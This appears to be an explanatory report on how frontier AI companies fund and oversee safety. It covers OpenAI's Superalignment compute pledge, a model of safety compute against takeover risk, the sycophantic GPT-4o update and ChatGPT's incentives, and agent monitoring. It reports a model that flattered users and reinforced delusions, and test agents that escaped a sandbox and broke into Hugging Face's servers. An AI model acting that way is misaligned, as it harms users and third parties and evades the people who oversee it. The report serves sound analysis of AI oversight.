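OpenAI set its compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" compute between budget meetings. About half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team told Fortune that the team's regular budget never came close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made them. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune.

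The team still got some research done. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, a small-scale version of people controlling an AI smarter than they are. But one person told Kahn that the lack of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, and Leike resigned within days. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and was sometimes "struggling for compute". OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. At least six other safety researchers had left OpenAI in the preceding months.

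Most of the evidence that OpenAI broke its promise comes from anonymous sources. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time gave them a reason to stay anonymous, because the company could take back the shares of former employees who criticised it. Altman said he had not known about the clause and that OpenAI had never used it. Leike publicly confirmed that the Superalignment team was short of compute, and the anonymous sources agreed that it got far less than a fifth. But they knew only about their own team, and the pledge, read literally, also covered other teams' work on the same problem. OpenAI also has until July 2027 to fulfil it. Still, OpenAI had called Superalignment its "chief basic research bet", so it would be odd if most of the promised compute had gone to other teams.

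It's harder to say why OpenAI refused the requests. Five of Kahn's sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and then stopped working at the company. On this account, the team lost the only member with enough influence to get it chips. A sixth source said the shortage had existed from the beginning, in which case the boardroom fight cannot be the main cause. Leike's remark about products points to commercial pressure. But OpenAI spent most of its compute on research in 2024, so the chips the team wanted were probably used more for training or testing new models than for serving customers. OpenAI needed those models to keep selling, so revenue may still have mattered.

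Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and promised to raise the level of safety work "to match the stakes of each new model". They emphasized testing models under development over theoretical ways of making future models safe. Such testing is useful, and it is easier to justify to a product team because it helps get a particular model released. The Superalignment team was working on systems that did not exist yet, so no launch depended on its work.

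OpenAI later disbanded two more teams with related purposes. In October 2024 it closed AGI Readiness, which advised the company on preparing for very capable AI. In February 2026 it also closed Mission Alignment, which promoted the company's mission to staff and the public. Both teams worked mainly on policy and communication, so their closure is weak evidence about how OpenAI divides its compute.

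### What share safety research gets now

Most public figures on how AI companies divide their compute cover research as a whole. The economist Li Gan (2026) collects several of them in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. The first three rows in the table are Epoch AI's estimates, and Gan calculated the other two from Anthropic's S-1.

| Company and period | Share of compute spending | What it covers |
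|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 75% | research |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about 50% | research |
| Anthropic, 2025 | about 60% | research |
| Anthropic, 2025 | at least 62% | everything except paying customers |
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | at least 73% | everything except paying customers |

For 2024, Epoch AI combined reports of OpenAI's compute expenses with its own estimates of what the company's released models cost to train. OpenAI owned few chips at the time, so its cloud bills covered nearly all the compute it used. The 2025 figure is consistent with a separate Epoch AI projection that OpenAI would spend about $9bn on research compute that year, out of a total that must have been around $17bn. The 60 percent for Anthropic comes from the breakdown of its expenses, in which 42 of every 70 dollars spent on compute went to research.

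Anthropic's S-1 shows that serving paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of its compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. The rest went to research, model development, free users and Anthropic's own use of its models, in unknown proportions. The maximum share for paying customers fell even though sales were growing quickly. Anthropic also states in the S-1 that demand for its compute has historically exceeded what it had available. Gan infers that Anthropic has been selling less than customers would buy in order to keep chips for research. If so, its safety researchers have been competing for chips mainly with colleagues who make models more capable, and less with customers.

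None of these figures shows how much compute goes to safety. A company that uses 73 percent of its compute for research could be putting a third of that into safety, or almost none, and its accounts would look the same. Anthropic does not separate safety from other research in its financial planning either. According to its S-1, it plans and assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

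Anthropic has published one direct estimate, which put safety work at about 6 percent of its research compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The estimate appeared in September in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with a plan to let outside evaluators work inside the company and check such numbers. The figure so far covers only one week and depends on what Gan calls best-effort labels, so it could be quite inaccurate.

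If research took 60 to 73 percent of Anthropic's compute, then 6 percent of research compute is about 4 percent of the total, compared with the 20 percent OpenAI promised. Anthropic spent $5.56bn on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to its S-1, up from $1.39bn a year earlier. Four percent of the 2026 figure is about $220m. If safety researchers need to run a certain set of experiments, the dollar amount matters, and a small share of a fast-growing budget may be enough. If the number of things that can go wrong grows along with the models, the share is the better measure.

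### Who should give up the compute

Gan's paper compares taking extra compute for safety from customers with taking it from capability research, based on how much each lowers risk for a given loss of service to customers. In the model, a regulator decides how one company divides its compute during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms top human experts. At full speed the period lasts 18 months. The company starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers, and its total compute doubles every six months.

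The speed of capability research is proportional to the square root of the compute it gets, so halving its share slows it to about 71 percent of its former speed. The company would reach the end of the period in month 22 instead of month 18. The delay is only four months because the company's total number of chips grows in the meantime.

Safety research builds up knowledge. Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, since staff learn something just by studying models already in use, and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share:

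speed of learning = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

The speed of learning is 1 when safety research gets 5 percent of compute, about 1.21 at 10 percent, and about 1.36 at 14.8 percent. Doubling the share from 5 to 10 percent therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

The catastrophe in Gan's model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Each month spent with a powerful AI system adds risk, and so does each step up in capability, however slowly the company takes it. Safety knowledge lowers every later risk by the same proportion. The total risk over the whole period is H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Gan assumes a probability of 75 percent at full speed, which makes H about 1.39.

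The regulator can now take compute for safety research from either customers or capability research. If it takes compute from customers, new models arrive on time, but customers get less service until the period ends. Taking it from capability research delays new models, which gives safety researchers more time before each dangerous capability level arrives but also prolongs exposure to existing models. In the baseline, the extra time matters more, and a unit of safety compute produces a 25 percent larger reduction in risk if it comes from capability research than if it comes from customers.

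But slowing capability research costs customers something too. Better models reach them later. They also have to wait longer for the end of the period, when capability research no longer needs its half of the compute and the company can give it to them. How much that second delay hurts depends on whether customers could use the extra compute. Gan compares the options after the safety share has already risen to 14.8 percent at customers' expense:

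| Share of compute customers can use after the period | Risk cut per unit of lost service, if customers pay | Risk cut per unit of lost service, if capability research pays |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| 63.5% | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| 45% | 0.084 | 0.111 |

The threshold is therefore 63.5 percent. If customers could use more than that, taking compute from them now sacrifices less than taking it from capability research, because a delay would deprive them of a great deal of service later. If they could use less, it is better to take the compute from capability research.

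For the main results, the regulator lets customers lose 11.5 percent of the service they would have had during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. If the safety share is constant, this loss allows it to rise from 5 to 14.8 percent, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 57.7 percent. Using more of the safety compute early lowers the probability to 51.0 percent for the same loss of service. Safety research then gets more than a third of all compute at the start, and its share falls back to 5 percent by the time capability is halfway to its endpoint. Starting early helps because the knowledge gained reduces nearly all the risk still to come, and because customers lose less when models are least capable and the supply of compute is smallest. Letting the regulator cut capability research as well lowers the probability by less than one further percentage point at this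 level of permitted loss, but by much more when the permitted loss is much larger.

### How far to trust the result

Gan does not present these probabilities as forecasts. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, as does the judgement that better precautions could lower it to 40 percent. Gan interprets that reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause and uses it to set how productive safety research is in the model. Gan therefore assumes that safety research works well, and calculates how best to use it. The proportional change in H is more informative than its level, because front-loaded safety spending cuts H roughly in half whatever the starting probability. A starting probability of 25 percent, for example, falls to about 14 percent.

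Gan's results depend heavily on the assumption that danger ends with the takeoff period. In one test, Gan assumed instead that all of the risk from the most capable models persisted after that period and fell only as safety knowledge grew. A constant safety share of 14.5 percent left the probability of catastrophe at over 99 percent, barely lower than at full speed.

The choice between the two sources also depends on how much of the compute capability research starts with. If it starts with more than 64 percent, it is the better source even when customers could use everything it frees, and below 42 percent customers are always the better source. The result also depends on how quickly extra service loses its value to customers, which is assumed rather than measured. If the value falls faster than in the baseline, the threshold rises above 100 percent, so the compute should always come from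 capability research. If it falls more slowly, the threshold drops to 43 percent.

Gan applies the rule to Anthropic, arguing that the extra safety compute should come from capability research and not from customers who already get less than they want. At least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in early 2026 went to something other than paying customers. The argument is reasonable, but the 73 percent includes free users and internal use, so the share spent on research could be below 64 percent.

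The model also leaves out revenue. Gan measures what customers lose in service, not in dollars, and the modeled company has no aims of its own. A real company that took compute from customers would lose sales at once, while one that took it from capability research would risk falling behind and losing sales later. An executive with a quarterly target might prefer to take compute from research, and one who fears a rival's next model might prefer to take it from customers, but either might decide to leave safety at 5 percent.

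### Proposals for a minimum share

Some researchers want to settle the matter with a rule. In 2024 the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan notes. Since the various figures are shares of different things, they are easier to compare once they are all shares of total compute:

| Figure | As stated | Rough share of all compute |
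|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 pledge | 20% of compute it had by July 2023 | 2% over four years, in the example above |
| Anthropic's estimate, July 2026 | 6% of research compute | 4% |
| Gan's constant safety share | 14.8% of all compute | 14.8% |
| Bengio and others | a third of research budgets | 18%, if research takes 55% |

A third of research budgets would be more than five times the share Anthropic reported. But the figure from Bengio and his co-authors also includes work on ethical use, and it covers spending in general, not only on chips.

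Recent proposals focus more on enforcement. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposed rules for slowing AI development in the United States, including minimum shares of compute for customers and for transparent safety research. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, November 2026) argued that companies should first report regularly how they use their compute, with outside auditors checking the reports. Without this, a company could get around almost any limit by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Anthropic supports measurement for a similar reason and calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, according to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026).

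In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) would add a limit on capability research. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, by a year. They think this is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable. In their hypothetical example, capability research falls from 64 to 19 percent of compute. Safety and other non-capability research gains only 7 percentage points, while serving customers gains 32. Unlike a minimum safety share, the cap could therefore raise a company's revenue for a while. That might make it easier for companies to accept, if it applied to their rivals too.

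So far governments have not required AI companies to devote a set amount of compute to safety research. Six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord in September 2026 that commits them to monitor their models and submit to independent audits, but according to Gan it sets no such amount.

The main practical objection to requiring a minimum safety share is that safety research and capability research are hard to tell apart. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better product. Companies could therefore start by relabelling work they were already doing. Gan tested how much this overlap matters by having the regulator choose a fixed division of compute before knowing how safety research works. This lack of knowledge added at most 0.15 percentage points of risk at the baseline budget when safety work did not advance capability, and as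 much as 5.9 points when it did.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that no definition can perfectly separate safety research from capability research. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let real capability research pass as something else, because companies will have an incentive to relabel their work. But a strict definition also catches some useful safety work, which would give companies subject to a cap a reason to do less of it. The Superalignment team's plan to build an automated researcher as capable as a human one would have been hard to classify, because such a researcher could work on making models more powerful just as well as on making them safe.

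## The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025 and the pull of usage figures

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people were using. The update made the chatbot flatter its users and agree with nearly anything they wrote. Some of OpenAI's own testers had disliked the new version, but OpenAI released it because it had done well in trials with users. The company withdrew the update within days.

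Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, a sycophantic model exploits "quirks in the human evaluators" to make its answers look better without improving them. When a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". But people also bring chatbots their quarrels, illnesses and suicidal thoughts, and OpenAI admitted that the update could validate doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions.

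### How user ratings entered the training

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), described the training in more detail.

After pretraining, OpenAI trains a model to imitate good answers and then applies reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The model's behaviour depends on how much weight OpenAI gives each signal.

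The April update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a business plan with a serious flaw. A candid answer points out the flaw, while a flattering one praises the plan. The main reward signal, which measures quality, scores the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering answer 0.6. But only 50 percent of users would give the candid answer a thumbs-up, compared with 90 percent for the flattering answer. The total reward is a weighted average of quality and approval.

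| Weight on users' approval | Reward for candid answer | Reward for flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The two answers tie when approval has a weight of one third. Suppose the developer tests two changes that each add 20 percentage points to the weight on approval. Either change alone leaves the candid answer ahead, but both together put the flattering answer ahead, although nobody at the company wanted flattery.

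Choosing a model by how many people come back can have the same effect. Suppose 100 people ask about the plan. After a candid answer, 40 drop the idea and don't return the next day. After a flattering answer, only 10 do. The flattering model has a return rate of 90 percent and the candid model 60 percent, even though the candid model gave better advice. The return rate is a tempting measure because people often return to a product they find useful, but it doesn't distinguish those people from the ones who return for praise.

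OpenAI relied on users' preferences for more than this one update. It asked ChatGPT users millions of times a day to choose between two answers and used their choices to train GPT-4o, according to the Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Early versions trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning. Some employees warned that relying too much on users' choices could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using them because users liked GPT-4o so much.

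### Why OpenAI launched the update anyway

OpenAI checked the update in four ways before releasing it to everyone:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | maths, coding, chat quality, personality | generally good |
| Safety evaluations | mainly misuse by malicious users, plus questions on topics such as suicide | no barrier to launch |
| Live test with a small group of users | ratings, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | users liked it |
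| Conversations with expert testers | how the model felt to use | some found it "slightly off" |

None of OpenAI's checks before launch measured sycophancy, although the company's published rules for its models discouraged it. Anthropic, a rival, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

OpenAI wrote that it had to choose between the good numbers and the testers' subjective doubts, and that it launched because of the "positive signals from the users who tried out the model". It said this was "the wrong call".

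For the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that OpenAI tested several candidate versions of the update on users. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of one version, called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought that HH's answers flattered people and were aimed too much at keeping conversations going.

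The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. Either way, the people responsible for judging the chatbot's manner could object to a launch but could not stop it.

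OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it had seen enough complaints to change the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI could respond quickly because the fault was visible, with users posting absurd examples online, and because it had an older model ready to use.

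But the older model, an update from March known as GG, was also too flattering. Altman said that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further and lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. It therefore removed the worst version but accepted a milder form of the problem.

OpenAI promised to block launches over behaviour problems, including problems with deception and personality, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the user data looks good. If it keeps that promise, testers who have concerns about a future model should have more power over its launch than the Model Behavior team had.

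### Harm to vulnerable users

The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. An accountant in New York came to believe he was living in a simulation, and asked whether he would fly if he jumped from a 19-storey building fully believing he could. ChatGPT assured him he would not fall, according to *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*.

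These cases show that ChatGPT reinforced some people's delusions. Whether it caused their illness is harder to establish, since some might have become ill anyway. The April update can't explain most of the harm, because it was live for only a few days. Adam Raine, a teenager in California, began discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March 2025 and died in April. The Times reports that the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but also discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him practical instructions near the end. His parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death in August, and by November the company faced five such lawsuits. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI is legally responsible for the deaths, which the conversations alone can't establish. After the Raine suit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

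OpenAI had some warning. In 2020 its staff argued over Replika, an app that used OpenAI's technology to give people artificial companions, with whom they often fell in love. Gretchen Krueger, who then worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the Times that harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". But in early 2025 the team that investigated misuse of ChatGPT was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

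OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had also surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, so a company can't treat heavy use as proof that it is serving someone well. This doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, because unhappy people may talk to chatbots more.

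Later in 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of users, or about 560,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Another estimate was that 0.15 percent, or 1.2 million people, showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. Many people in any group that large would have symptoms even without using a chatbot. But mental health professionals told the Times that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because 5 to 15 percent of people may be prone to delusional thinking.

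### When the safer model was less popular

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found it better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Some users complained that GPT-5 was cold and said they had lost a friend.

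In mid-October Altman said that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". The company let users pick a personality such as "friendly" or "quirky", and planned to allow erotic conversations for adults. That month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" to all employees. According to four employees, he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we’ve ever seen" and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

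This is the clearest evidence that pressure for growth affected how OpenAI thought about a safety improvement. It shows that managers saw the safer model's unpopularity as a commercial problem, but not that they knowingly made ChatGPT more dangerous to solve it. In principle, a model could handle a crisis better without having a colder manner. In October, OpenAI released another update that it said was better at recognising distress.

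In early December Altman went further by declaring a "code red". He told staff it was "a critical time for ChatGPT" and that OpenAI would delay other work, including advertising, to improve it, Fortune (2025) reports. Google's Gemini 3 model had recently become a serious competitor. In the memo, Altman asked for better speed, reliability and personalization, according to Newsday. He also wanted "better use of user signals", the kind of data involved in April's flattering update. Futurism, in *Sweating AI Bullets*, took this to mean that OpenAI would accept more sycophancy to increase engagement. That is possible, but a company can use ratings safely if it balances them with other signals, and OpenAI had by then promised to test for sycophancy before each launch.

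OpenAI still missed its internal target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). It passed that number by August 2026. In February 2026, it permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, despite protests from devoted users. OpenAI gave up little by ignoring them, because only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day, which Fortune (2026) estimates to be perhaps 100,000 people.

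### Advertising in ChatGPT

The code red postponed advertising only until February 2026. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* reports that OpenAI first showed ads to people in the United States on its free and cheaper plans, and said it would always offer a plan without them. The annualized run rate of ad revenue rose from $100m in March to $1bn in August, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate*. It was $2bn before the holiday season and $3bn in early December, just after Cyber Monday on 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Since advertisers spend unusually heavily around Cyber Monday, the $2bn figure is probably the better guide. Even $3bn is only about 6 percent of OpenAI's total run rate.

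OpenAI projects $100bn of advertising revenue by 2030, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). WPP Media forecasts that the whole world market for ads in generative AI will reach $100bn by then (Axios, 2026), so OpenAI would need all of it. In August, with more than a billion weekly users, it was earning at most about $1 a year in advertising from each. Even with two billion users, it would need $50 a year from each to reach its target, so it would have to show more ads, charge much more for them, or both.

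To choose an ad in ChatGPT, a language model infers what the user wants from several turns of the conversation. The system then runs an auction among advertisers and places the winning ad (Osmundson, 2026, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*). Depending on the country and the user's settings, it may also use earlier activity in ChatGPT.

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) sets out the company's rules for advertising. OpenAI labels ads and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's answers, and it says ads do not influence those answers. Advertisers cannot see private conversations, and users can control how much OpenAI personalizes their ads.

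If OpenAI follows these rules, a hotel chain can't pay to have ChatGPT recommend its hotels. But the rules don't cover every way advertising could shape the product. For example, OpenAI might find that people click on more ads when ChatGPT ends its answers with an offer to compare hotels. It could then train ChatGPT to make that offer more often, while still labelling every ad and keeping advertisers from influencing any answer. The company says its measures of trust have "remained strong" as advertising has expanded, but it gave no figures in the announcement. It also plans to explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT, which could make it harder to keep ads separate from answers.

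### Whether OpenAI optimises for time spent

OpenAI says it does not optimise ChatGPT for the time people spend on it. Its spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Times that the company wants to help users "thrive and reach their goals". She said it also looks at whether people come back, which it takes as a sign that the product is useful. OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement".

Several of its decisions fit this account. ChatGPT now suggests breaks during long sessions. According to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026), the default model that OpenAI introduced in May 2026 asks fewer unnecessary follow-up questions when people want casual advice. A company trying to prolong conversations would probably have kept those questions. In most ad campaigns, advertisers also pay per click or aim for outcomes such as purchases, so a short conversation about buying a washing machine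 may be worth more to OpenAI than an evening-long conversation for companionship.

The denial may well be accurate, but time spent is only one measure of use, and the denial doesn't address the measure that favoured HH. Employees described daily return rates and daily active users, both of which OpenAI can pursue without trying to lengthen conversations. Turley's team had tracked such figures since early 2023, when some colleagues questioned why they mattered. OpenAI has also continued to train on what users like. It explained at the launch of GPT-5 that the system that decides which model handles a request learned partly from users' preferences, and it said that a 2026 model, GPT-5.3 Instant, "directly reflects user feedback" on tone and conversational flow. Such feedback can make a model less irritating as well as more flattering.

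### What each kind of revenue rewards

OpenAI made the April decision nine months before it tested any ads, so advertising can't have caused it. ChatGPT then earned money from consumers mainly through subscriptions, which also reward a company for being liked. OpenAI's four main sources of revenue create somewhat different incentives:

| Source | What brings in more money | What a longer conversation does | Main risk |
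|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer subscriptions | people who sign up and don't cancel | adds cost but no income | encouraging attachment |
| Business contracts | employers who find the work useful | depends on the contract | ignoring harm to outsiders |
| Pay-per-use access for developers | more text processed | adds income | supplying apps that depend on heavy use |
| Advertising | more clicks and purchases | adds income if people click on more ads | steering people towards shopping |

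A subscriber who chats for five hours a day pays the same fee as one who chats for ten minutes, but costs OpenAI more to serve. The company would prefer a customer who uses ChatGPT a little and never cancels. But someone who thinks of the chatbot as a friend is unlikely to cancel, so flattery can be profitable even when longer conversations add costs without adding revenue.

Each question from a free user used to cost OpenAI money, although some free users later subscribed and the number of free users impressed investors. Advertising gives the company a direct reason to want them back each day. It also funds access for people who can't afford a subscription, a real benefit and the main one OpenAI cites.

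Business customers have less use for flattery. If a model praises a programmer's faulty code, the fault remains and may cause the employer problems later. In 2026 OpenAI shifted its focus towards coding tools and business customers, partly in response to Anthropic's success with them, according to CTech's *“Code red”: OpenAI rethinks its all-things-AI strategy*. This should make daily user counts matter less to the company as a whole, though not necessarily to the team that runs ChatGPT.

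When OpenAI sells developers access to its models, it earns money from whatever their apps encourage people to do. Replika's users brought in revenue by talking to their AI companions. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and OpenAI banned adult content in its customers' products.

Anthropic said in a Super Bowl commercial that its chatbot, Claude, would remain free of ads. That removes the incentive to steer conversations toward ad clicks, but Anthropic still sells subscriptions to consumers, who can cancel if they find Claude less agreeable than its rivals.

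## How OpenAI and Anthropic monitor their own AI systems, and what it costs

Users complained that OpenAI's April 2025 update flattered people, so the company learned of the problem within days. A model still in training or testing has no outside users, so a company will notice a fault only if its own staff or software check for it. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and OpenAI took more than a week to notice. Both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training that summer and greatly expanded their monitoring.

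### Chips, staff and AI agents

A company can monitor who uses its chips and for what, what its staff do, and what its AI agents do.

Records of chip use show which team ran which job and how much hardware it took. Managers need these records to enforce budgets, and can also use them to find a training run that nobody approved. The records show little about how a model behaved during the run. Good records also let a company tell outsiders where its compute goes. OpenAI has not disclosed how much of its compute it now monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Neither company's August account of its monitoring names the team that keeps such records.

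The main worry with staff is that someone will steal or leak a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Access controls determine who can open a system, compartments limit each project to the people who need it, and leak prevention blocks or flags suspicious data transfers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes cutting the number of accounts with standing access to weights or customer data, and blocking outbound traffic from the company's computing clusters by default. The company's security team led that work.

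An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Monitoring software reads the agent's actions and often its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that this reasoning does not always accurately reflect a model's motives.

Restricting which employees can use a model does not automatically restrict the agents they run. Only a few OpenAI employees could use the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, but those employees could start a large number of agents at once.

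At OpenAI, the most serious alerts about agents go to the safety, security and research teams. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, judges whether safeguards are adequate and makes recommendations to executives. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees all of this at board level. Anthropic has separate teams for security, monitoring and the quality of training environments, but its August account does not say which executive or committee they report to.

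### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, without some of the safeguards its products have. The agents were supposed to stay inside a sandbox, a testing environment isolated from the internet. Some of the tasks were probably impossible, and agents looked for the answers elsewhere. They eventually ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

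OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the tests before then. The sources for the May entry in this timeline are Constantin (2026), *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, and Axios. Axios also covers the June alert, and the later entries come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents using the internet without permission | Let the evaluation continue |
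| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents exchanging messages | Decided not to stop the evaluation |
| 5 July | Staff found unusual activity after an internal service failed | Opened a security incident and rebuilt the service |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 17 July | OpenAI learned that someone had attacked Hugging Face | Asked whether its own data was affected |
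| 19–20 July | A new alert led staff to evidence of OpenAI's involvement | Stopped the evaluation |

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer that might be a victim. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) likewise reports that employees did not know about the break-in for several days.

The July outage was perhaps the best chance. Staff repaired the service and closed some of the weaknesses that agents had used, but agents were reaching the internet again by 8 July. Staff had treated the problem as a fault in one piece of software, and the tests that gave agents a reason to look for a way out continued.

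Part of the explanation is that OpenAI was not watching this kind of work closely. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, said the company's monitoring had focused on models in internal use and on frontier reinforcement learning runs, and had not covered all training and inference that used tools. The technical report, released eight days later, described the earlier effort as focused on internal coding "rather than research workloads". The two descriptions differ on how closely OpenAI watched training, but under either, a test like this could go largely unwatched.

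OpenAI estimates that its new system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it after learning what to look for. Another alert might not have helped anyway, because staff had received one two weeks before the break-in and let the test continue. OpenAI conceded that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response. It also promised to settle who may pause an activity, isolate a system or decide to notify outsiders when a model misbehaves. Such behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents, so each team could easily assume that another would act.

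OpenAI later searched its logs back to January and found dozens more incidents. In one, an agent breached an Australian health-care system in June. The Australian government says OpenAI took 84 days to notify it, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

### The August response and the 30-minute rule

The break-in caught OpenAI's officials by surprise, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from doing research that let them run code or use tools with internet access, then let that work resume one workload at a time. In late July it also began a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and it put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

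OpenAI's second reason for slowing down was early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. OpenAI made that judgement on 7 August, after the two-week pause had begun, so the break-in probably caused the pause.

The new monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in. It also covers any use of Astra with tools. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model produces at each step. When something looks suspicious, more powerful AI systems check what the agent did and wrote for problems such as data theft or attempts to defeat a safeguard.

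OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting the activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to prove that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

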